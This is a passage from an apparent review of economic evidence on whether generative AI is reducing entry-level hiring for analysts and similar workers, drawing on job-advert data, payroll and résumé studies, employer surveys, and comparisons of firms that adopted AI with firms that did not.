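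The size of the effect is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gaps between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI shrink when they account for education. This matters more for analysts than for support agents, whose jobs rarely require a degree. A poor job market for graduates could explain much of any decline among analysts.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives some evidence that the problem is not confined to graduates. It found that unemployment had risen by similar amounts among young people with and without degrees over the previous two to three years. Between the year to March 2023 and the year to March 2026, employment rose by 4.9% in management, business and financial occupations, which include most analysts, and by 3.1% in professional occupations. Like the official counts, though, the 4.9% figure covers workers of all ages.

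### Entry-level adverts in New York City

New York has more finance and consulting jobs than any other American city, so its job adverts should be informative about analyst hiring. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that entry-level technology jobs there had fallen by 49%. The figure comes from *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), by Will Markow and Eli Dvorkin for the Center for an Urban Future, a local think tank. It counts job adverts rather than hires, and covers 2022 to 2025 according to 星島日報's *紐市初級科技職位暴跌近半* (2026).

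The 49% figure mostly covers programmers and other IT staff. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, writes that it refers to "computer and mathematical" occupations. The official classification puts data scientists in that group, so the figure probably includes some data analysts. Financial, management and market research analysts belong to business and financial operations instead. Wilkins lists financial operations among the other fields with much less entry-level hiring, but gives no number. A number for the official group would not isolate analysts anyway, because the group also includes accountants, recruiters and project managers.

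Markow and Dvorkin also found that entry-level adverts fell by 29% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 21% in those with minimal exposure. If each group had 100 adverts in 2022, the exposed group would now have 71 and the other 121, a shortfall of 41%. This gap is larger than the payroll studies found, but adverts usually change more than employment, because an employer can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone.

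Starting the comparison in 2022 makes the fall look worse, because employers were still recruiting heavily after the pandemic, particularly in technology. According to the Stanford lab's dashboard, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes. A comparison that starts in 2022 includes those earlier declines. The think tank itself lists higher borrowing costs and economic uncertainty among the pressures on employers.

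An earlier report from the same think tank is hard to reconcile with these figures. Bloomberg's *For young New York job hunters, entry-level roles are vanishing* reported that the number of entry-level jobs available in the city fell by 37% between 2022 and 2024. The total cannot have fallen that much if the steepest fall, in the most exposed occupations, was 29%. Either adverts recovered in 2025 or the two reports counted entry-level jobs differently. The earlier report also found that paid internships in the city fell from nearly 11,000 in 2019 to just under 7,000 in 2024. Internships are a common way into finance, so this may matter as much to would-be analysts as the number of jobs. But AI cannot have caused any part of that fall that came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

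In the September report, Markow and Dvorkin found that job prospects were improving for technology workers with data-analysis skills, and that entry-level adverts asking for AI skills had grown by 20% since 2022. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, found little sign that AI had caused national job adverts to fall more for exposed occupations than for others.

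Growth in jobs for people with data skills doesn't necessarily make it easy for graduates to find their first one. For *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), NPR interviewed Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who began by applying for entry-level data analyst roles. Since September 2025, she had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews, but no offer. This is one person's experience, and because AI has made applications so easy to write, a high number of them is weaker evidence about demand than it used to be.

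### Graduate intakes in accounting, consulting and banking

Large professional firms recruit graduates in yearly classes, so the size of a class is a direct measure of entry-level hiring. News coverage often mixes classes that have already started with classes that firms only plan to recruit.

Business Insider reported in August 2025 that the accounting and consulting firm PwC planned to cut entry-level hires in its US business by about a third, from 3,242 in the 2025 financial year to 2,197 in 2028. The internal presentation it reported on listed AI as one reason. PwC could revise the plan if it wins more work or AI proves less useful than expected, so this is evidence of what managers expected in 2025, not of jobs already lost.

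British newspapers reported in June 2025 that the big accounting firms had cut their actual graduate intakes in Britain between 2023 and 2024, KPMG by 29%, Deloitte by 18%, EY by 11% and PwC by 6%. AI is unlikely to be the main explanation for this pattern, because all four firms could buy much the same tools, yet KPMG's cut was nearly five times PwC's. Consulting was also in a slump after its pandemic boom, and firms need fewer trainees when fewer staff resign. Many of these recruits were training to be auditors or tax advisers, so the figures are only a rough guide to analyst jobs.

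Goldman Sachs has cut its intern intake only slightly, though large Wall Street banks have discussed much deeper cuts to analyst hiring. In April 2024 the New York Times reported that executives at banks including Goldman and Morgan Stanley were discussing whether AI would let them cut their incoming analyst classes by as much as two-thirds. Goldman took about 2,700 summer interns that year and about 2,600 in 2025, a fall of roughly 4%. Interns are the main source of its graduate recruits, although the total covers the whole bank. Applications rose from about 315,000 to 360,000 over the same year, so the share of applicants accepted fell from about 0.9% to 0.7%, mostly because more people applied.

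Banks also hire according to how many takeovers they expect to advise on. The value of deals worldwide fell below $3 trillion in 2023, its lowest in about a decade, and recovered strongly in 2025. Analyst classes recruited in the slump would have been small with or without AI. The classes recruited since the recovery are a better test, because if banks are doing many more deals with no more juniors, it will be much harder to attribute the lack of hiring to a weak market.

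### AI as an analyst's assistant

Whether banks need fewer junior analysts depends partly on how AI affects their current analysts' work. The oldest evidence concerns Google Translate, which also appears to have slowed the growth of translators' jobs. In *Breaking the Language Barriers?*, Fang and Lin (2023) studied how accurately US stock analysts predicted the annual profits of American companies with foreign operations.

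Google added languages to Translate in stages from 2006, which let Fang and Lin compare affected companies with others. They counted a company as affected once at least 10% of its subsidiaries were in countries whose main languages Google Translate supported. A company with 50 subsidiaries, six of them in Germany, would count as affected from the first year, because German was one of the original nine languages. If only one of the 50 were in Germany, the company would serve as a comparison.

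After a company became affected, the errors in analysts' average forecast fell by 6.5% of a standard deviation relative to the comparison companies. The improvement was small, but there was no sign of it before the languages became available. Analysts also began asking companies more questions about the countries concerned. Forecasts improved more for analysts who were less likely to know the language and for those with no colleagues covering companies in the relevant country.

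Fang and Lin interpret this as technology complementing analysts' skills. That seems right for forecasting, but they did not study hiring. A tool that helps analysts who have no foreign colleagues to ask could also make a brokerage less willing to employ such colleagues.

Experiments with language models come closer to the work of juniors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks and randomly allowed some of them to use GPT-4. When the tasks suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. On a business problem chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage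 points less likely to find the right answer.

This comparison groups consultants by skill, not seniority, and the weaker ones are not necessarily new. Models are also far better than they were in 2023, so they would now fail on fewer problems. Still, the result resembles the one for support agents, where AI helped the weakest most.

In accounting, experienced workers were better than juniors at stepping in when the software's answer was uncertain, according to *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025). The paper combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized businesses. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and businesses using it closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Accountants chose whether to use AI, so these productivity gains may partly reflect who adopted it. The difference in judgement is easier to believe, because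 noticing that an entry looks wrong is a tacit skill that takes years to learn.

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, found a similar limit among stock analysts. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI assistant, Mercury, to its subscriptions at no extra cost. The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other sources, using 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

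After the change, FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI made information easier to collect without giving analysts more time to check it.

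The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet, but not who had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so many of the later reports came from people who had not relied on it before. Results were similar when the researchers classified analysts or whole firms instead of single reports, and they found no comparable change for Bloomberg or two other data suppliers. An industry-wide trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, but analysts may still have turned to FactSet for their most demanding reports.

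If accuracy suffers most in small teams, a firm that uses AI to produce more analysis may want juniors to check it. This would be a different job from the one juniors used to do, and the accounting results suggest that beginners are not very good at it at first. The firm may also find a way to check the analysis without juniors. Xue and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict profits from the same reports and company data. On average it did slightly better than the human analysts, and its accuracy did not fall when the reports became richer.

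## What do job adverts and employers' own statements show?

Job adverts show who firms are trying to recruit, often months before any hires appear in payroll records, and they often describe the work. In surveys, managers can give reasons for their hiring decisions. But both sources record only what employers say. A firm can advertise a job and hire nobody, or say in a survey that AI will reduce its recruitment and then recruit as before.

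### How researchers count adverts

Most of the American research on adverts uses data from one company, Lightcast. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, its software copies new adverts from job boards and company websites, and has drawn on more than 220,000 current and past sources. The same job often appears on several sites, so the company discards up to 80% of the adverts it collects as duplicates. It counts adverts with matching details, such as title, employer and location, as one if they appear within 60 days of each other. The count can therefore overstate hiring when an employer re-advertises one post for a year, which can add six adverts, and understate it when an employer fills ten identical posts from one advert.

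Lightcast's *Job seniority* explains that a classifier looks for signs in an advert's title or text that the employer wants a junior or senior applicant. It labels everything else "Intermediate", which in practice means unspecified. The company would rather miss a junior advert than mislabel one, so many junior adverts have no junior label. In a sample of 9.4 million US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, used in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), 7% had the junior label, 6% the senior label and 87% neither. If an employer drops the word "junior" from its adverts and changes nothing else, the number of adverts labelled junior falls.

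### A fall that began before ChatGPT

The best-known argument against an AI effect comes from *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet. They analysed 238 million US adverts from September 2019 to August 2025 and ranked occupations by the AI exposure score used in the ADP payroll study. Adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

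In these highly exposed occupations, junior and senior adverts fell roughly in parallel from the spring 2022 peak, and junior adverts levelled off sooner. If employers had been using AI to replace beginners in particular, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT quickly enough to explain the payroll figures. In the first version of the ADP study, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies until that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of US businesses with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The survey probably missed staff who used a chatbot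 on their own initiative, but managers are unlikely to have cut graduate hiring because of chatbot use they didn't know about.

Google sells AI to employers, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI is not hurting beginners. But Google is not the only source for the timing, as Wang and colleagues found that adverts across all occupations peaked around the second quarter of 2022. The ADP researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, now accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the declines before 2024 were probably not due to AI alone. The remaining dispute is mostly about what has happened since then.

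### Why a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group first

Iscenko and Curto Millet have a separate explanation for why the payroll data show losses among workers aged 22 to 25 but not among older workers. People leave the youngest group when they turn 26, and only new hires can replace them, while older groups also gain members as younger colleagues age into them. Any general slowdown in hiring will therefore show up first among the young, even if employers are not avoiding beginners.

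Suppose an occupation employs 100 people at every age from 22 to 65. Each year 100 people start at 22 and the 100 oldest retire. Employers then permanently halve their recruitment, without dismissing anyone.

| Years after the cut | Aged 22–25 | Aged 26–30 | Aged 31–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 350 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 300 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 250 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 200 | 500 | 3,500 |
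| 5 | 200 | 450 | 3,500 |

After three years, the youngest group has shrunk by 37.5% and no other group has changed. A complete hiring freeze would shrink the youngest group by 25% in the first year, the figure Iscenko and Curto Millet give.

This is a good reason not to treat a fall among the young as proof that AI is replacing junior work, but it doesn't rule AI out. The table would look the same if AI had led employers to halve recruitment. The argument also requires hiring to have slowed more in exposed occupations than in others. Ageing cannot explain that difference, which Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute to rising interest rates.

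The example also assumes that nobody quits or changes employer in mid-career. People of all ages leave their jobs, so a general hiring freeze would shrink the older groups too. In the ADP data, employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10% between late 2022 and June 2026. Firms may have kept more of their experienced staff because fewer people were leaving, but a freeze that applied equally to everyone would be unlikely to produce that much growth.

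Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply, among other things, that the rate at which workers aged out of the 22-to-25 group hardly changed. This does not answer the argument, because in the example exactly 100 people turn 26 in each of the first four years and the group still halves. They also point out that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the rate needed to replace those who left, but did not do so for other workers. This shows that exposed occupations did worse, which both sides already accept.

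Their stronger reply is that the gap is similar among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they rely on new hires. They also argue that a temporary shock should have faded by now, whereas the gap was still widening in June 2026. The table suggests that this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single lasting cut in hiring can keep shrinking the youngest group for four years. A cut in spring 2022 could therefore do so until spring 2026, though quitting would bring the group to its new size sooner. If the gap keeps growing well into 2027, a one-off cut in 2022 will no longer plausibly explain it. By then the shortfall should also have begun to reach people in their late twenties.

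### Studies that find larger falls for beginners

Other researchers have found that AI did reduce entry-level adverts, often with the same Lightcast data. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), a World Bank paper, covers 285 million US adverts from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. It compares occupations where AI is more likely to replace workers with others that are about equally exposed to AI but where replacement is less likely. After ChatGPT's release, adverts in the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12% relative to the others. The gap was 6% in the first year and 18% by the third. For jobs that did not require an advanced degree, the gap was 18%, and for jobs that did not require extensive experience, it was 20%.

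This does not necessarily contradict the parallel decline that Iscenko and Curto Millet found. Suppose junior and senior adverts in exposed occupations both fall from 100 to 70, while junior adverts elsewhere fall from 100 to 85. Junior adverts in exposed occupations have then fallen no more than senior ones, but they have fallen about 18% relative to junior adverts elsewhere. Both results are correct in this example, and employers have cut back on exposed work at every level.

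The two studies also define entry-level jobs differently. A job that asks for a bachelor's degree and two years' experience would probably count as entry-level for Liu and colleagues, but few such adverts are likely to have Lightcast's junior label.

Studies disagree partly because their data start at different dates. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, analysed 368 million adverts going back to 2016. After ChatGPT's release, adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to less exposed ones in the same metropolitan area, industry and month. Within exposed occupations, junior adverts fell considerably more than senior ones. But that gap had opened in 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from the pandemic, and did not visibly change after the release. Simply comparing the periods before and after November 2022 would have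 made ChatGPT look like the cause. The extra fall in junior adverts also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each occupation's suitability for remote work. Lambert and Schindler's analysis of adverts and online profiles also suggests that remote work is a cause.

Cerina and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT reduced the total number of adverts for exposed work, but not that it made employers prefer senior applicants. They still found that junior adverts fell further, which conflicts with the parallel lines in the Google economists' charts. One possible reason is that Cerina and colleagues compared adverts within the same area and industry and measured exposure by actual AI use. Another is that Lightcast reclassifies its whole archive every four weeks, so two teams that download the data at different times may not be analysing quite the same adverts.

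The choice of exposure measure may also explain why Liberty Street Economics found little sign of an AI effect on adverts. A score that combines tasks AI can take over with tasks it speeds up can hide a fall in one group behind growth in the other. Cerina and colleagues found the drop mainly in occupations where people actually use language models, and it was less closely linked to what the models could do in theory. Broad totals can also hide a decline. In the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no reduction in adverts among firms or industries that had adopted more AI. However, they counted all of a firm's adverts together and say that their results do not rule out losses in particular occupations.

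Westby and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, adverts for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to adverts for senior developers. The relative decline was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering. Employers also asked for more experience under the same job titles, so some jobs still advertised as junior were no longer open to complete beginners.

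### Changes in what adverts ask for

Wang and colleagues studied this kind of change across the whole economy. They used one language model to extract the tasks from each advert and another to judge whether AI could halve the time each task takes. This gave each advert an exposure score between 0 and 1. The average score rose to 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered.

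The score can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they describe the same kind of job with fewer exposed tasks. From the third quarter of 2023, the first change accounted for 52% of the decline and the second for 39%, with the rest due to the two happening together. The decline among senior adverts came mostly from changes in which jobs employers advertised, while among junior adverts employers also described the same kinds of job with fewer exposed tasks.

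These results describe the content of adverts and do not show that the number of junior adverts fell faster. The average score began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, when technology and finance firms were cutting recruitment anyway. The baseline is 2021, when demand for office workers was unusually high. The rewriting of adverts for comparable jobs is more suggestive of AI, because a recruitment slump alone would not obviously change the tasks listed for the same job. But an advert's text can change when the work does not, particularly if AI has started to write it.

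### AI agents and adverts since late 2025

Most of these studies cover the period when AI mainly answered questions. Since late 2025, companies have made much more use of AI agents, software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* using OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Agents' share of the text processed there rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

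They estimated each listed company's exposure from how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use. They then tracked the firms' Lightcast adverts after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a new version of its coding agent, at the end of September 2025. Over the next six months, growth in adverts was 4.7% lower at firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. Before the release, exposure had no significant relationship with growth in adverts. Growth was 4.5% lower for non-senior jobs, while the effect for senior jobs was not statistically significant.

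Interest rates began rising more than three years before this fall, so they are a much less likely explanation here than for 2022. But the measure is indirect, and share prices may move with agent use for other reasons. In a related analysis of the whole period, the link between exposure and fewer adverts was strongest among health companies, which are not the most obvious users of coding agents. The results are also weak evidence about beginners, because "non-senior" includes every advert that does not clearly ask for a senior applicant, and these made up 94% of adverts in Wang and colleagues' sample.

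### Adverts that employers may not mean to fill

Adverts can also become a less reliable guide to hiring. In an experiment on an online job market, the economists Emma Wiles and John Horton offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their advert. Those employers posted more jobs but did not make more hires.

Writing an advert used to take some effort, which discouraged managers who were unsure whether to hire. Suppose 100 managers are thinking about recruiting. Without AI, 60 post an advert and 40 of them hire. With AI drafting the text, 75 post an advert and the same 40 hire, so adverts rise by a quarter without any increase in hiring.

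If managers in office jobs use AI to draft adverts more than managers in warehouses or hospitals do, advert counts will overstate hiring in exposed work, and studies based on them will underestimate any AI effect. This could partly explain why Liberty Street Economics found so little. Researchers have not measured how many adverts in the Lightcast data were written by AI, so nobody can yet correct for this.

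### What managers expect

Surveys of employers generally find widespread use of AI and few job losses so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In the Philippines, BusinessWorld (2025) reported that 67% of the outsourcing firms surveyed by their trade association were using AI and 8% had cut staff because of it.

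Even a 0.7% fall in staff could be serious for beginners. If workers aged 22 to 25 are 8% of a firm's staff and the firm makes the entire reduction by not replacing those who leave, their numbers fall by almost 9%.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years, with a significantly larger reduction for entry-level staff. This contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would expect to hire more experienced people to supervise the software. If the managers are right, experienced workers will make up a larger share of new hires only because hiring of beginners will fall further.

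The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. About half, chosen at random, considered work that was standardised and clearly structured, while the others considered work that required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The managers then rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

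Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing to use AI, equivalent to slightly more than half of them choosing the next answer down the scale. They also considered human checks on the AI's output more important, but only by 0.15 points. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the type of work caused the difference, rather than the managers' general enthusiasm for AI.

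The answers suggest that employers might hire fewer beginners because managers see AI as a substitute for the routine tasks that beginners have traditionally started on. That would put a support agent who resets passwords more at risk than a trainee of the same age who handles complaints. If employers wanted fewer juniors only because AI makes each one more productive, the complexity of the work should matter much less.

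However, the managers were making a hypothetical decision with no consequences for them, and their ratings on a five-point scale can't be converted into a number of jobs. The sample also has a larger share of large firms than the German economy. The managers based their answers on what they thought AI could do in mid-2026, so the advantage of complex work could shrink as the models improve.

### Should we believe employers who blame AI?

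Companies that announce job cuts often have reasons to mention AI. Investors may think better of a firm that replaces staff with software than of one that cuts staff because it hired too many people in 2021. Some of the companies, such as Salesforce, also sell AI. In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts and stressed how quickly AI was changing business. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture.

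Even if every such claim were true, AI would account for a small share of announced job cuts. The American firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the reasons employers give for cuts, counted about 55,000 attributed to AI in 2025, out of about 1.2 million. The count is also a poor measure of entry-level hiring, because it leaves out reductions in recruitment, such as a firm hiring 50 graduates instead of 100.

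Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Blaming it can provoke staff, unions and politicians, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found when it had to withdraw its 45 job cuts. In March 2025, New York State added a question about AI and automation to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. None of the hundreds of employers that filed in the first months named AI as a cause. An answer on an official form carries more legal risk than a remark to investors, so a company might reasonably say less about AI on the form.

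Managers may also not know that AI has affected their hiring. A translation agency may get fewer orders because its clients have started using chatbots, even if the agency doesn't use AI itself. If a survey asked why it had stopped taking on trainees, its managers could truthfully answer that demand was weak, and the survey would record no AI effect.

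## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners?

An occupation's exposure score is the same for every call centre, whether or not it uses a chatbot. When payroll data show employment of young agents falling relative to that of other workers, AI may be the cause, but so may offshoring or weak consumer spending, which also hurt call centres more than building sites. Comparing a call centre that uses a chatbot with one that doesn't removes much of this doubt. Both face the same interest rates and recruit from the same school-leavers, so if only the first cuts recruitment, the chatbot is a much more likely cause.

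Adopters are firms that show some direct sign of using generative AI, such as spending on it or advertising for people to install it. Researchers can rarely assign AI to whole firms at random, the way Alibaba did with individual agents, so the main studies compare firms that made different choices. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) warn of four problems with such comparisons: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption badly, firms change their hiring in anticipation of AI, and adoption affects firms that don't adopt.

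### US firms that recruit AI specialists

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for companies that were trying to build generative AI into their own work. They began with almost 199 million US job adverts posted since September 2021 and kept the roughly 603,000 that mentioned terms such as ChatGPT or prompt engineering. They then used a language model to pick out about 132,000 adverts for "GenAI integrators", people whose job would be to introduce or run the technology inside the firm. A law firm's advert for someone to set up software that drafts contracts would count, but its advert for a lawyer who is comfortable with ChatGPT would not.

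A firm is an adopter if it had posted at least one of these adverts by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the 281,111 firms in the sample but have 16% of the jobs. The share of staff's LinkedIn job descriptions that mention generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters between early 2021 and late 2024, compared with 0.7 points at other firms, so the adverts seem to identify firms that use more AI.

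The employment figures come from Revelio Labs' collection of online résumés. Revelio gives each job one of seven seniority levels, based on the job title, the person's earlier career and their age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior.

Between 2015 and 2022, junior employment followed almost the same path at adopters and non-adopters. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023. Six quarters later, according to the May 2026 version of the paper, it had fallen by about 9% relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

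The researchers got the same 9% when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes shocks that affect the whole firm. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first integrator advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

Slower hiring accounts for the fall in junior employment. From the start of 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter relative to non-adopters, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Promotions rose too little to matter. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, but they divide 4.0 by 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which is evidently the average for all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a drop of about 25%. This smaller figure also fits the employment result, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter for six quarters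 would remove about 17 of the average adopter's 225 or so junior staff, or 8%.

The fall was largest among juniors from mid-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' junior adverts relative to non-adopters', although this result is only weakly significant. Senior adverts did not change in a similar way. The researchers found no sign that juniors were taking over seniors' work, which is how a tool that helps beginners most might have protected their jobs.

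### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a very different result by asking workers about AI directly. With Denmark's national statistics office, they surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support specialists, accountants, marketing professionals and office clerks. In the latest round, held in late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. Denmark keeps monthly records of every employee's earnings, hours and occupation, so the researchers could link the answers to what happened at each workplace before and after ChatGPT's release, including what happened to people who had since left.

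About 43% of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots. Even where the employer had done nothing about AI, about 40% of workers had used one at work. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied its own chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one every day.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, all this had little measurable effect on earnings or hours. The estimates are close to zero and rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The same was true of daily chatbot users and of those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

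Early-career employment fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Changes in hiring and departures were also similar at both, even where employers provided training and their own chatbot as well as encouragement.

The Danish study was precise enough to detect a fall as large as the American one. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employees, and the estimates rule out a change in that share of more than a third of a percentage point at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If these workplaces had lost 9% of their early-career staff, as in the American study, and kept everyone else, the share would have fallen to about 7.3%, a drop twice as large as the Danish estimates allow. Humlum and Vestergaard also calculate that chatbot adoption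 could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall fall of about 0.6 points in the early-career share.

The estimates for single occupations are much less precise, so a moderate effect on Danish support agents alone could have gone undetected. The data also end in December 2024, before companies began using AI agents widely.

Humlum and Vestergaard did find one change. By the end of 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have recently moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or clerical work. Chatbots may help newcomers do jobs they have not trained for, which would make it easier to change careers, though not necessarily for young people to start one. Newcomers may also be more likely to use chatbots because they have more questions.

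The American and Danish results may differ because the researchers defined adoption differently. The Danish adopters encouraged staff to use a chatbot, which is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI, as the American adopters did. But if that explained the difference, the Danish workplaces that did the most to adopt AI should show at least a small decline in beginners, and they don't.

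### Firms that pay for AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 US firms using payment records, which show when a firm started buying AI and how much it spends. The firms were customers of Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills. A firm became an adopter in the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. The study grouped adopters by their initial spending per employee. The 1,664 heaviest spenders paid about $34 per employee a month, and the rest paid about $3.

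In the two years after adopting AI, firms that spent heavily on it increased their total staff by about 10% more, and their entry-level staff by 12% more, than similar firms that had not yet started buying it. Their customer-service staff grew about 6% more. Total and entry-level employment did not change significantly at firms that spent little on AI.

This is almost the reverse of the résumé study's result, even though both teams used Revelio's data and counted the same two seniority levels as entry-level. But Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were much larger firms, with 546 employees on average. The heavy spenders had 27, about ten of them in entry-level jobs, so a 12% increase is roughly one extra beginner per firm.

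Small and large firms may use AI differently. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies expected bigger cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected bigger increases in technical jobs. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, among the very largest US companies outside technology, average headcount was similar at every level of AI adoption. That comparison covers workers of all ages, so it could hide a fall among beginners.

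Companies can also replace people who are not on their payroll. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp data to follow firms that bought work through online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of them spent nothing there. The firms that relied most on freelancers cut their marketplace spending most and increased their AI spending most. For every dollar they cut from freelance spending, these firms spent about three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic.

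The three-cent figure would measure the cost of replacing a freelancer only if AI had caused the whole fall in spending. Stevens chose firms that were buying freelance work in two particular quarters. Some of them would have finished their projects and stopped buying anyway, and the heaviest buyers had the most spending to cut. The firms most reliant on freelancers had also spent unusually heavily at the end of 2021, a possible pre-trend that Stevens acknowledges. Among firms with the next-highest reliance on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents.

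Stevens' result supports the evidence from freelance platforms that translators and writers have lost work. The result doesn't show whether the freelancers were beginners, and a firm that drops its freelancers might still hire more employees.

### Coding assistants and earlier AI

Programmers are outside the three occupations considered here, but firms' use of a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot is easier to track than their use of a general chatbot. Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues that linked Copilot to more entry-level hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found the opposite. Firms in this study hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, and the researchers estimated that adoption lowered this to 51 or 39, depending on the method. The estimate of 39 uses an instrumental variable, as the Google Translate study did, to try to isolate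 adoption unrelated to a firm's hiring plans. Even a fall of 16 hires a quarter is small for firms with an average workforce of 8,000.

Before Copilot, 72% of these firms' junior technical hires went into jobs that consist largely of writing code. The researchers estimate that adoption cuts this share to 52%. Hiring of non-technical staff, including accountants, did not change.

Studies of AI before ChatGPT generally found that adopters kept growing. Hampole and colleagues (2025) used the text of résumés to work out which tasks each company's AI could do between 2010 and 2023. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, demand fell for the occupations most affected, but the firms became more productive and hired in other occupations, so total headcount barely changed. Meng and Chen add that an occupation lost less when AI affected only a few of its tasks. A support agent who no longer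 looks up account details, for example, can spend more time on complaints. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4% without reducing employment in the short run. Neither study separately measures the effect on beginners, who could lose out even if a firm's headcount is steady.

### Firms choose whether to adopt

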